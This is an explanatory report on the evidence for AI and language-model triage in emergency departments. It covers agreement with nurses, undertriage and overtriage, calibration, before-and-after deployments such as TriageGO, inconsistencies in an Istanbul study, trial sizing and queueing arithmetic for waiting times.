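| Wong and Wong | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 236 in Hong Kong | Consensus of senior triage nurses | Kappa 0.80 with a plain prompt, 0.90 with retrieval |
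| Aljohani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) | 353 children in the United States | Level assigned by a nurse | Same level in 48% of cases before adaptation, 74% after |

In Thessaloniki, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 scored highest, each with a kappa of 0.47. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.40, and ChatGPT-5 scored 0.26 in its Thinking mode and 0.18 in its faster Instant mode. All seven models tended to overtriage, but ChatGPT-5 Instant underpredicted admissions, identifying fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. Nedos and colleagues excluded answers that were in the wrong format or named clinics that did not exist. These made up 9.6% of cases for DeepSeek, so its kappa covers only the patients for whom it gave a usable answer, although a working department would still have to triage the others.

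Several popular models produced these scores with one general instruction, and they could probably do better. In the German study, only the stepwise prompt produced substantial agreement, and Benning and colleagues concluded that the structure of the prompt appeared to matter more than the type or size of the model. But no model agreed well with nurses on which patients could go to the urgent care practice next door instead of the emergency department. Kappa for that decision was 0.30 or lower, so the models' answers are a poor basis for sending patients elsewhere.

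In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, in a small study of 138 patients arriving at a hospital in Riyadh. The model chose the same triage level as the emergency physician in 86% of cases. A senior consultant reviewed the 21 disputed cases without seeing either answer and agreed with the model in nine. Nobody reviewed the cases on which the model and the physician agreed, so the study did not count any mistakes they shared and may make the model look more accurate than it is.

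### Fewer errors or safer errors

Wong and Wong also looked at what happened to patients after triage, which allows a comparison with the nurses who originally saw them. Of the 226 patients with follow-up, 13 had a life-threatening course, 117 needed substantial treatment or admission, and 96 needed neither. Their harm index gives 5 points for each life-threatening case placed at level 4 or 5, 2 points for each case placed there that needed substantial treatment or admission, and 1 point for each mild case placed at levels 1 to 3.

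| | Life-threatening, placed at 4–5 | Needed treatment or admission, placed at 4–5 | Mild, placed at 1–3 | Points | Points per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0 | 13 | 18 | 44 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, plain prompt | 0 | 8 | 30 | 46 | 20.4 |
| MECR-RAG | 0 | 6 | 19 | 31 | 13.7 |

MECR-RAG's lower score comes entirely from the middle group. It moved seven of the nurses' 13 undertriaged patients to a more urgent level and did not undertriage any others. That could matter a great deal at this hospital, where level-3 patients typically wait about 32 minutes and those at levels 4 and 5 about 240. But the overall difference in harm between MECR-RAG and the nurses could easily be due to chance (P = 0.29). MECR-RAG scored better than the nurse on 14 patients, worse on 8 and the same on 204.

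The study was also too small to establish safety for the sickest patients. Even with no misses among 13 life-threatening cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about one in five. Retrieval may even worsen triage for urgent patients. The experts placed 46 patients at level 1 or 2. The plain prompt put all 46 at one of those two levels, while MECR-RAG put three of them at level 3, though this difference could also be due to chance.

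The adapted small model disagreed with nurses on 26% of the children, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. But it put about 22 children whom nurses had placed at level 2 into levels 3 to 5, compared with about 8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's errors were mostly in the other direction, with about 97 children from levels 3 to 5 marked as level 1 or 2, compared with 9 for the small model. The small model therefore produced about 88 fewer false alarms but 14 more misses, or about six fewer false alarms for each additional miss. GPT-4o is the better choice for a hospital that considers a miss more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, even though it agrees with nurses much less often.

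That calculation treats the nurses' levels as correct, but physicians who reviewed the first 100 cases agreed with the nurse in only 74%. Aljohani and colleagues also left out children with mental-health problems and those who went straight to a treatment room, and chose test cases with unusually complete notes. Most of the gain may not require a language model, since BERT, an older and simpler text model trained on the same task, disagreed with nurses on 29% of the children.

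### When the evidence arrives in a conversation

*From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers on language software in emergency care, warns that tests on completed records make the software's triage look more accurate than it is. A finished triage note contains the results of the nurse's questioning. If it mentions that a woman's last period was eight weeks ago, the nurse has already asked the question that reveals the danger, and the software doesn't have to. None of the 46 papers reported clinical use in an emergency department.

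Tests in which a model picks the more urgent of two patients can have the same problem. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* reports a study in which an earlier model chose correctly for 89% of 10,000 pairs, but the patient histories came from physicians' notes, which record what a doctor learned after triage. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, pairs drawn from 228,104 children's visits. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

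Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on triage when information arrives piece by piece. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026. Given completed records, they reached a kappa between 0.59 and 0.70. The researchers then used software to turn records into 425 conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked each model for an ESI level at five points. The first was after four turns, when the patient had stated the main complaint, and the last was at the end of the conversation.

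Agreement was lower at every point in the conversation than with the completed record, and it generally did not improve as the conversation went on. Deleting the opening turns changed the scores, but deleting later ones made almost no difference. A model with this pattern would assign the 28-year-old a triage level when she mentioned abdominal pain and hardly change it once her missed period and fast pulse came up.

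GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both picked out warning signs from the later turns of the conversation, and found more of them in urgent cases. The models went wrong in converting those signs into a triage level. For the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the typical probability assigned to the correct level fell by a factor of two to six over the conversation. Turning on extended reasoning did not solve the problem.

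In another test on 50 of the conversations, models and three clinicians could choose when to commit to a triage level. Most models decided a quarter or half of the way through the remaining conversation, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. The clinicians reached a kappa of at least 0.89. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.30, compared with 0.28 for GPT-5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.6.

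That gap may be a different size with real patients. Nurses rarely agree so closely in practice, which suggests that the simulated conversations made the right level unusually clear to a trained reader. The sample also had roughly equal numbers of patients at each level, whereas real departments see mostly level 3. But the models also failed to improve with more evidence in 50 conversations written by emergency clinicians. A hospital considering a tool that questions patients or listens at the triage desk should therefore not rely on results from completed notes.

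### What the Harvard study tested

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, April 30, 2026) tested whether a model could name a patient's illness from the information available at triage, but not whether it could decide how urgently the patient needed care. News coverage that spring linked the Harvard study to triage, under headlines such as Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*.

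The researchers used the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave the information recorded at triage to o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, and to two internal medicine physicians, and asked each for up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source. The model's list included the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 51 patients (67.1%). The physicians' lists did so for 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%).

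An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), lists the triage nurse's note and the acuity level the nurse had assigned among the model's inputs, so the model already had the answer to the triage question. All the patients in the sample were admitted to a general medical ward or medical intensive care, so the study could not show whether a model would prioritise too many people with minor problems.

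A diagnosis names the cause of an illness, while a triage level reflects the harm that waiting could do. Two patients with pneumonia can need different levels if one has a cough and the other is struggling to breathe. A nurse may not know whether a woman with a racing pulse and low blood pressure has a ruptured ectopic pregnancy or a burst appendix, but still know that she cannot wait. The grading also gave as much credit for identifying a minor illness as for identifying a deadly one.

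Another experiment in the paper is closer to triage. For 18 teaching cases, the researchers measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on the model's first list. The preview version of o1 included a median of 92%, not significantly more than doctors or the older GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency department experiment a proof of concept and note that decisions there often center on triage and immediate treatment rather than diagnostic accuracy. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the opening of the press release was "too optimistic" for the same reason.

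The result is still relevant to triage because it shows that a model can infer a lot from a short note. A good list of possible diagnoses could also help a nurse at decision point B, where a suspected condition can justify level 2. In Harvard Magazine, Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, named triage as a promising use. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) described the finding more precisely, as better performance at diagnosis, and noted that the model worked from text alone.

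### Missing cues, wording, repetition and confidence

A language model that reads text cannot see a patient's color or hear labored breathing, but it can use these signs if the nurse writes them down, unlike a tool limited to fixed fields, such as TriageGO. Aljohani and colleagues tested the effect of leaving such signs out by removing the physical examination from the children's summaries. GPT-4o's overall disagreement with nurses fell from 57% to 51%, but the share of children it moved down from level 2 to levels 3 to 5 rose from 2.3% to 10.3% of the whole sample, a danger that a hospital tracking only overall agreement would have missed.

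The way a case is described also affects the triage level a model assigns. Before adaptation, Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with nurses on 59% of the children when it read the original notes and on 52% when it read short summaries of them. But undertriage rose from 6% to 21% with the summaries, possibly because they leave things out. A physician who checked 50 summaries found no invented facts, but judged 10% not fully faithful to the note, mostly because of omissions.

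A technique that helps one model may not help another. Giving GPT-4o the ESI handbook cut its disagreement from 57% to 48%, but the same handbook raised the adapted Qwen model's disagreement from 26% to 66%, mostly through overtriage. The benefit of retrieval in Hong Kong is therefore specific to that combination of model, guidelines and past cases.

Models can also give different answers to the same question, because they normally choose their words partly at random. Benning and colleagues found substantial variability in 23% of the cases they repeated. Developers can reduce the randomness, but Wong and Wong did so and still saw small differences between five runs. Taking a majority vote can reduce this variation, but it doesn't correct errors that the voters share. In the conversation study, the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct levels. When Aljohani and colleagues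 had three copies of their adapted model vote, each with different instructions, undertriage rose from 13% to 25%.

Having a nurse recheck only a model's low-confidence answers works only if stated confidence tracks accuracy. Researchers measure this with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% for 60 patients and 70% for another 40, and its answers are correct for 60% of each group. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. In the German comparison, the error ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and most models were overconfident.

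### Tests of newer models

Newer models appear to give more useful confidence ratings. *ELICITED* (August 2026) tested models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on interactive triage based on hospital records. Most models were at least as confident when they severely undertriaged a patient as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they severely undertriaged a patient than when they were right, so low stated confidence could serve as a warning. They also undertriaged patients by two or more levels less often than several models with freely downloadable weights. A nurse would still have to catch the severe errors that these two models make with high confidence.

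Other tests from autumn 2026 were narrower. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two tools that question patients directly. The one built on GPT-5.2 undertriaged less often than the one that relied mainly on GPT-4o. But the tools also differed in their questions and triage method, so the newer model may not explain the difference. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases, some with misleading cues. Written cases allow a controlled comparison, but they don't test whether a model can get the relevant facts from a patient.

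Newer models also still do worse on the most urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three models on 150 patient questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically acceptable answers to 88% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81% and Grok 4.1 to 74%. All three did worse on high-risk questions than on low-risk ones, and emergencies and acute symptoms were the weakest category for each. The questions resemble what a patient might type at home, so the percentages do not predict performance at a triage desk. But the gap between high-risk and low-risk questions shows why a hospital should ask for separate results on its most urgent patients, since an average over all patients can hide the errors that matter most.

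## What studies of AI triage in live use show about safety

The tests described so far used past records, written cases or simulated conversations. They can show that a tool sorts patients well, but patients become safer only if nurses act on its good recommendations and reject its bad ones. There is little evidence on whether nurses do this. In the most informative study from live use, nurses marked 83.1% of critical-care patients as urgent after their departments introduced TriageGO, up from 78.8%, but the study had no comparison group. A study in Istanbul reported far fewer deaths with AI triage, but its figures are inconsistent. Three recent reviews found no randomized trial of AI triage.

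### What each kind of study can establish

The table lists the main ways to test a triage tool, from the weakest evidence about its effect on patients to the strongest.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Run the tool on completed visits | How well the tool ranks and sorts those patients | Whether it works with the information available at the desk |
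| Silent trial | Run it on arriving patients and hide the output from staff | How well it performs on current patients | What nurses would do with its recommendations |
| Before-and-after study | Compare results before and after staff start using it | Whether triage changed | Whether the tool caused the change |
| Randomized trial | Let chance decide which patients, shifts or departments get it | Whether the tool caused the change | Whether another hospital would see the same effect |

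How well nurses triage with a tool depends on which of its recommendations they follow, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose nurses working alone recognize 80 of 100 critical patients. A tool recognizes 85, made up of 73 whom the nurses also found and 12 of the 20 they missed. If the nurses accept half of those 12 recommendations, they find 86 patients. But the tool rates as non-urgent the other seven patients the nurses found on their own. If the nurses also follow it on three of those seven, the total falls to 83. If they follow it on all seven, the total is 79, one fewer than without the tool. Researchers can't observe these choices in past records or a silent trial.

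### What past records show

In October 2026, Ashour and El-Banna reported a pooled AUC of 0.874 for AI triage. It came from four studies published between 2018 and 2021, so it doesn't measure how current language models perform. The 95% confidence interval of 0.845 to 0.898 describes the average across studies. The prediction interval, the range expected for a result in a new setting, is more relevant to a hospital installing one tool, and it runs from 0.803 to 0.922. Conventional triage in the same four studies had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.797, so a tool at the bottom of the prediction interval would be barely better than the best of them.

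In each study, the AI model had a higher AUC than conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120. Part of that gap may come from ties between patients at the same triage level. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, mostly because of one very large study based on a national registry. Excluding that study barely changed the pooled AUC, which was 0.865 without it.

The review's projections of missed patients and false alarms depend on how common critical illness is. Where a study did not report the rate, Ashour and El-Banna typically assumed 5% to 10% of visits. A tool that raises sensitivity by four percentage points prevents 40 misses per 10,000 visits if 10% of patients are critically ill, but only eight if 2% are. A hospital would need to redo the calculation with its own rate.

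Reviewers disagree about the quality of the underlying studies. Ashour and El-Banna graded 14 prediction-model studies with a standard checklist for bias and rated one as having a low risk of bias. Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, applied the same checklist to a mostly different set of 14 and rated 11 as low-risk. The second assessment looks generous, since only three of its 14 studies reported calibration and only five tested the model on patients from outside the setting where it was developed. All 14 used past records, and only one linked its model to a direct improvement in care, fewer missed electrocardiograms.

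### Tests on arriving patients

In the Riyadh study of GPT-4, as in a silent trial, the model could not influence the physician's decision. Alomari and colleagues report that the emergency physician triaged each patient as usual, and a research assistant entered the patient's details into the model only afterward. But the assistant collected those details on a standard form, and a nurse on a busy shift may record less.

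Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals by Mount Sinai Health System in New York. A model trained on more than a million earlier visits and more than 500 nurses each predicted which patients would need admission. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve its accuracy. The study is good evidence that the model can help a hospital plan its beds, but weaker evidence about triage, because a patient who needs admission may not need to see a doctor urgently.

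In their review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found six studies of clinical impact, the smallest with 146 patients. The largest, from one Chinese hospital, combined past and live data on 22,272 patients. It reported a mistriage rate of 0.9% with a machine-learning system and 1.2% with traditional triage, a difference of three patients per 1,000. The review's abstract gives the reduction in mistriage as 0.3% to 8.9% across studies, but the upper figure appears to be a mistake. The only 8.9% in the review's results is the undertriage rate of a symptom app, not a reduction in mistriage.

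### TriageGO before and after

Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied TriageGO in daily use at three emergency departments in one US health system. The journal NEJM AI published their results as *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. The departments introduced the tool on different dates. The researchers compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it, a total of 174,648 visits.

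In their economic evaluation of the same deployment, Levin and colleagues report the number of patients at levels 3 to 5. Subtracting this from the total gives the number at levels 1 and 2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 (urgent) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 (low acuity) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
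| Critical-care patients marked urgent | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Emergency-surgery patients marked urgent | 41.2% | 39.2% |

After TriageGO was launched, nurses in these departments placed 169 of every 1,000 patients who went on to need critical care at levels 3 to 5, down from 212 before. They marked the other 83% or so as urgent, close to the 82% that Wandl and colleagues found for the ESI alone. The comparison is rough because hospitals differ and studies define critical care differently.

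The most encouraging result is that nurses found more critical patients without simply marking more people urgent. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed and their share of all visits fell, whereas lowering the threshold for urgency would have raised both. Taken at face value, the table shows that nurses sorted patients better, without the extra false alarms that Ashour and El-Banna projected.

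Patients may also have been less sick on average in the second period. The departments had 7,840 more visits after the launch, and many of the extra patients could have had minor problems. But low-acuity assignments rose by 12,366, so the extra visits alone can't explain the whole increase. Some patients whom nurses would previously have placed at level 3 probably went to levels 4 and 5. This change most needs a safety check, because a critical patient placed at level 5 lowers sensitivity no more than one placed at level 3, but may wait in an area with less equipment and fewer checks. A hospital considering the tool should ask how many critical-care patients were at levels 4 and 5 in each period.

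The study detected no change for patients who needed emergency surgery. The share of them marked urgent went from 41.2% to 39.2%, although the press account *What if AI ran ER triage?* lists surgery among the needs to which nurses became more attentive. These low figures are less alarming than they look, because TriageGO's broad definition of emergency surgery includes many people with appendicitis who can safely wait at level 3. The definition also includes ruptured aortas, so a hospital should ask for separate results on the operations that can't wait.

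These figures describe where nurses placed patients, not how soon treatment began. Sax and colleagues found delays at Kaiser that varied by condition, so better triage may speed up care for only some patients.

#### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses who usually agreed with TriageGO and nurses who often departed from it. The nurses with high agreement performed better. *What if AI ran ER triage?* notes that these nurses may simply be better at triage, so the result does not establish that the others should follow the tool more closely.

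More accurate nurses could agree with the tool more often even if no nurse ever looked at the screen. Suppose the tool is right about whether a patient is urgent 85% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the nurses' errors. A nurse who is right 90% of the time would agree with it on 78% of patients, because both would be right on 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85) and both wrong on 1.5% (0.10 × 0.15). A nurse who is right 70% of the time would agree with it on only 64%.

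A hospital can test whether the nurses' skill or the tool explains the gap by measuring how often each nurse agrees with the tool during a silent trial, before anyone sees its recommendations. If the same nurses already differ from their colleagues, skill explains at least part of the gap. The tool is a more likely cause if the gap appears only after launch.

#### What else changed between 2021 and 2023

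The launches took place between May 19, 2021, and April 4, 2023. If those are the launch dates for the first and last departments, the "before" period at both covers the winter and the "after" period covers the summer. For the first department, that winter was 2020–21, when American hospitals were filling with COVID-19 patients.

Such differences could bias the result in either direction. A patient with severe COVID-19 often has a low oxygen saturation that any nurse would notice, which would raise sensitivity in the earlier period and hide part of the tool's benefit. Exhausted staff in a crowded department may miss more patients, which would exaggerate the benefit. The meaning of the outcome can also change, because a full intensive care unit accepts only very sick patients, who are the easiest to recognize on arrival. Staff turnover and the training that comes with a new system could also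 have changed triage.

A concurrent control would help separate these influences from the tool's effect. A staggered launch provides one, because a department still waiting for the tool goes through the same season and epidemic. If sensitivity rose by 4.3 points at a department with TriageGO and by 3 points over the same months at a department without it, the best estimate of the tool's effect would be 1.3 points. The published rise from 78.8% to 83.1% is not adjusted in this way.

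Ashour and El-Banna raised the same objection to the team's companion paper, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025). They rated it at serious risk of bias because it was an uncontrolled before-and-after study, so other changes over time could have affected the results. Taylor's, Hinson's and Levin's papers all describe the same deployment, so a sales presentation that cites all three is citing one body of evidence.

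Beckman Coulter, the manufacturer, funded the NEJM AI study, and three authors of the companion paper list the company among their affiliations. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they do mean that people with an interest in the results chose which outcomes and periods to compare. A repetition by a hospital system with no such ties would be more informative than another paper on the same three departments.

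### The Istanbul study of Infermedica

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three triage systems at a state hospital in Istanbul that receives about 3,000 emergency visits a day. Over 23 days in October and November 2024, nurses triaged 6,000 adults with Infermedica, 6,000 with the ESI and 6,000 with the Manchester system. Infermedica is software from a Polish company that asks questions about symptoms. The nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, answers follow-up questions, and receives a risk score and a recommended category.

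| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients classed as "poor" risk | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Triage errors in reviewed charts | 0.93% | 2.17% | 2.70% |

The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

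#### How many deaths the result implies

The text and tables give odds ratios for death, not numbers of deaths, but the width of the interval allows an estimate. A confidence interval narrows as events accumulate, so a narrow one requires many deaths. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use for odds ratios, the standard error is

(ln 0.47 − ln 0.32) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.098

For two groups of 6,000 patients with a and b deaths, the square of the standard error is approximately

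1/a + 1/b + 1/(6,000 − a) + 1/(6,000 − b)

This formula and an odds ratio of 0.39 together imply about 150 deaths with Infermedica and 370 with Manchester. Rounding in the published interval could change both estimates by around 15%. Boğa also adjusted the odds ratio for age, vital signs and other factors, which usually widens an interval, so the true counts could be higher. Readers can check the estimates against the paper's chart of recoveries, intensive care admissions and deaths.

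These numbers would mean that 2.5% of the Infermedica patients and 6.2% of the Manchester patients died before leaving the emergency department. In most emergency departments, far fewer than 1% of patients die during the visit, even counting those who arrive in cardiac arrest. Boğa excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment, so the rates should have been lower still. The difference would also mean one death prevented for every 27 patients triaged with Infermedica. Shortening the wait by 20 minutes can't plausibly prevent that many deaths among patients who were stable on arrival.

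#### Figures that do not fit together

Boğa describes the patients as randomized but also calls the study observational. The selection of patients is hard to reconcile with random assignment on arrival. The study excluded anyone who visited more than once during the period, but nobody could know at a first visit whether a patient would return, so at least some patients must have been excluded after triage.

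The groups also differ more than random assignment should allow. The study classified patients as good, moderate or poor risk using vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, and the classification was meant to work identically for all three triage systems. Yet one group of 6,000 had 593 poor-risk patients and another had 1,198, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, which would explain some of the additional deaths, or the triage system influenced the classification. The definition of poor risk also includes severely abnormal vital signs and a need for immediate treatment, although the study excluded such patients.

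Another problem is that the error rates don't match the number of charts reviewed. Two physicians reviewed 300 charts from each group, but the table gives errors out of 6,000: 57 for Infermedica, 130 for the ESI and 162 for Manchester. The percentages cannot come from 300 charts, since 0.93% of 300 is 2.8 charts and 2.17% is 6.5. The closest possible counts are about 3 errors for Infermedica, 6 or 7 for the ESI and 8 for Manchester. A difference between 3 and 8 errors in groups of 300 charts could easily arise by chance, but the table reports the odds of that as less than 1 in 1,000.

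Other details conflict as well:

- The ethics committee's approval is dated June 3, 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit. The committee waived individual consent because the study involved no intervention beyond standard care, but the hospital's standard was a three-color system, and nurses used three other systems for the study.
- The satisfaction table lists 6,000 patients in each group, although 12,800 of the 18,000 completed the survey. No Infermedica patient gave a score below 8 out of 10, and no Manchester patient gave one above 8.
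- The definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the emergency department, presumably a drafting error.

An earlier paper from the same hospital does not resolve these questions. Boğa (2025), in *The effects of patient triage management strategies on clinical outcomes*, compared the ESI with the Manchester system in 12,000 patients. One part of the paper dates the study from September 1 to October 15, 2024, and another from October 1 to November 1. Either way, it overlaps with the Infermedica study. One table reports 59 deaths with the ESI and 170 with Manchester, and another reports 122 and 328. These pairs give odds ratios of about 0.34 and 0.36, but the abstract reports 0.72. In the earlier paper, 1.5% of ESI patients were heavy users of resources, compared with 41.4% in the later one, though a change of definition might explain the difference.

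How the inconsistencies arose is unclear, and they may be mistakes made in preparing the papers. But they affect the deaths, the errors and the way patients entered each group, which a hospital would rely on. Infermedica promotes the "61% lower odds of mortality" in a one-page sheet for customers. According to the sheet, the company neither conducted nor sponsored the study, and Boğa reports no ties to the developers. That independence removes one source of bias, but the study is not a sound reason to buy the product until someone reconciles the published figures with the patient records.

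### The missing randomized trials

Ashour and El-Banna searched two international trial registries and the published literature, and updated the search in December 2025. Only one of the 27 studies they included was a randomized trial, and it tested remote triage without AI in 2014. Mohamed and colleagues found no randomized or prospective study, and none of the six studies that Abdalhalim and colleagues reviewed was randomized. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai were nonetheless using the same AI triage system by mid-2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, a survey of their nurses' views of it.

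A trial that randomized individual patients would be difficult to run because patients share a queue. If the tool moves one patient up, someone in the comparison group waits longer, which exaggerates the tool's benefit. Nurses who have learned from the tool's recommendations may also triage differently without it, which hides part of the benefit. Randomizing whole shifts or departments reduces both problems. A hospital group that intends to introduce the tool everywhere can still randomize the order in which its departments start, and compare those that have the tool with those still waiting for it.

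The trial also has to be large. To detect a change from a proportion p₁ to a proportion p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the sample-size formula, 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise in sensitivity from 78.8% to 83.1%, the trial needs about 1,300 critical-care patients per group. If 2% of visits involve such a patient, it needs about 130,000 visits across both groups.

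A trial would need more visits to detect a change in hospital deaths, about 295,000 for a fall from 1.0% to 0.9% of visits. Randomizing by shift instead of by patient raises that number, because patients on the same shift have the same staff and crowding. The number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per shift and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 100 patients per shift and a ρ of only 0.01, it nearly doubles, to almost 590,000 visits.

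An average hospital cannot reach such numbers in a reasonable time, but large systems can. The Kaiser departments that Sax and colleagues studied together had about a million adult visits a year, as does the emergency department in Istanbul. Either could complete the smaller trial in less than two months.

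## Estimating the effect on waiting times and hospital finances

A triage tool that only changes the order of the queue makes some patients wait less and others wait more. To shorten waits overall, it has to save work or space, for example by sending more people with minor problems to a fast-track area. After three departments introduced TriageGO, the median stay fell by 19 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool. In randomized trials without AI, giving triage nurses a wider role saved about as much time. Employees of TriageGO's parent company have calculated a large financial gain from the tool, but it depends on extra visits that the tool probably did not cause.

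### What reordering a queue can do

In a hypothetical department with one doctor and a single queue, nine patients an hour arrive at random. Treatment times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six minutes, so many are short and a few are long. The doctor is busy 90% of the time. If the doctor sees patients in order of arrival, they wait 54 minutes on average, because arrivals bunch together and the doctor has little spare time to catch up.

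Now suppose some patients get priority, though the doctor always finishes with one patient before calling the next. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives the average waits for priority patients (W₁) and for everyone else (W₂):

W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

W₂ = R / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

Here ρ is the share of the doctor's time that all patients take up (0.9), and ρ₁ is the share that priority patients take up. R is the average time a new arrival waits for the doctor to finish with the current patient, which is 5.4 minutes in this example.

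| Share of patients given priority | Their wait | Everyone else's wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 25% | 7 minutes | 70 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 35% | 8 minutes | 79 minutes | 54 minutes |

The average stays the same because of a conservation law that Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved for queues in general. Multiply each group's average wait by the share of the doctor's time that the group takes up, and add the results. The total is the same whatever the order:

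ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + … = ρR / (1 − ρ)

The proof is based on the backlog, measured in minutes of treatment still to do. Each arrival adds the same number of minutes, and each minute of the doctor's work removes one, regardless of the order in which patients are treated.

The law assumes that patients arrive at random at a steady rate, that one doctor treats them without interruption and is never idle while someone waits, and that the order in which patients are seen does not change how much treatment they need. Real departments meet none of these assumptions. They have several doctors and an afternoon rush, some patients give up and leave, and a patient who gets worse in the waiting room needs more treatment. The law is still a useful check on sales claims. A vendor who promises shorter waits for everyone should be able to name the step that will take less time.

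The table also shows how triage errors affect waiting times. With 25% of patients given priority, an undertriaged patient waits 70 minutes instead of 7. The other patients' waits fall by 63 minutes in total, too little per patient for anyone to notice. If staff overtriage and give priority to 35%, the extra 10 patients in every hundred each wait about an hour less, while the 65 without priority each wait 9 minutes longer. Nine minutes matters little to someone with a sprained ankle, but the 65 include the undertriaged patients, who now wait 79 minutes.

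These delays depend heavily on how busy the department is. With five arrivals an hour instead of nine, priority patients wait about 3.5 minutes and the rest about 7, so undertriage adds less than four minutes to a patient's wait. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration found the same pattern in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), which models software that reorders a radiologist's queue of scans. They calculated that such software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed settings.

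The baseline for scans was reading them in order of arrival, but in an emergency department a nurse already sets priorities. A triage tool can therefore shorten waits only to the extent that it prioritizes patients better than the nurse does. In the nine-an-hour queue with 25% given priority, critical patients wait 20 minutes on average if triage recognizes 78.8% of them, and just under 18 minutes if it recognizes 83.1%, the rates before and after TriageGO was introduced. The gain is uneven, with about 43 in every 1,000 critical patients seen an hour sooner and the rest noticing no difference.

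### Where real savings come from

Shortening each patient's treatment or assessment affects waits far more than reordering the queue. In the queue of nine patients an hour, cutting each treatment from 6 minutes to 5.4 would reduce the average wait from 54 minutes to 23, while adding 18 seconds to the original 6 minutes would double the wait to 108 minutes. The same arithmetic applies to the triage desk when it is the bottleneck. A hospital should therefore time the nurse's assessment with and without the tool, since a few extra seconds spent reading a screen can add more waiting time than better sorting saves.

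The conservation law also allows a lower average wait when some patients need less of the doctor's time than others. Suppose half the patients in the nine-an-hour queue need three minutes and half need nine. Patients seen in order of arrival wait 68 minutes on average. Seeing the quick patients first lowers the average to 48 minutes, although the slow ones then wait 87. Seeing the slow patients first raises the average to 114. Sorting by urgency often raises the average too, because the sickest patients tend to need the most care.

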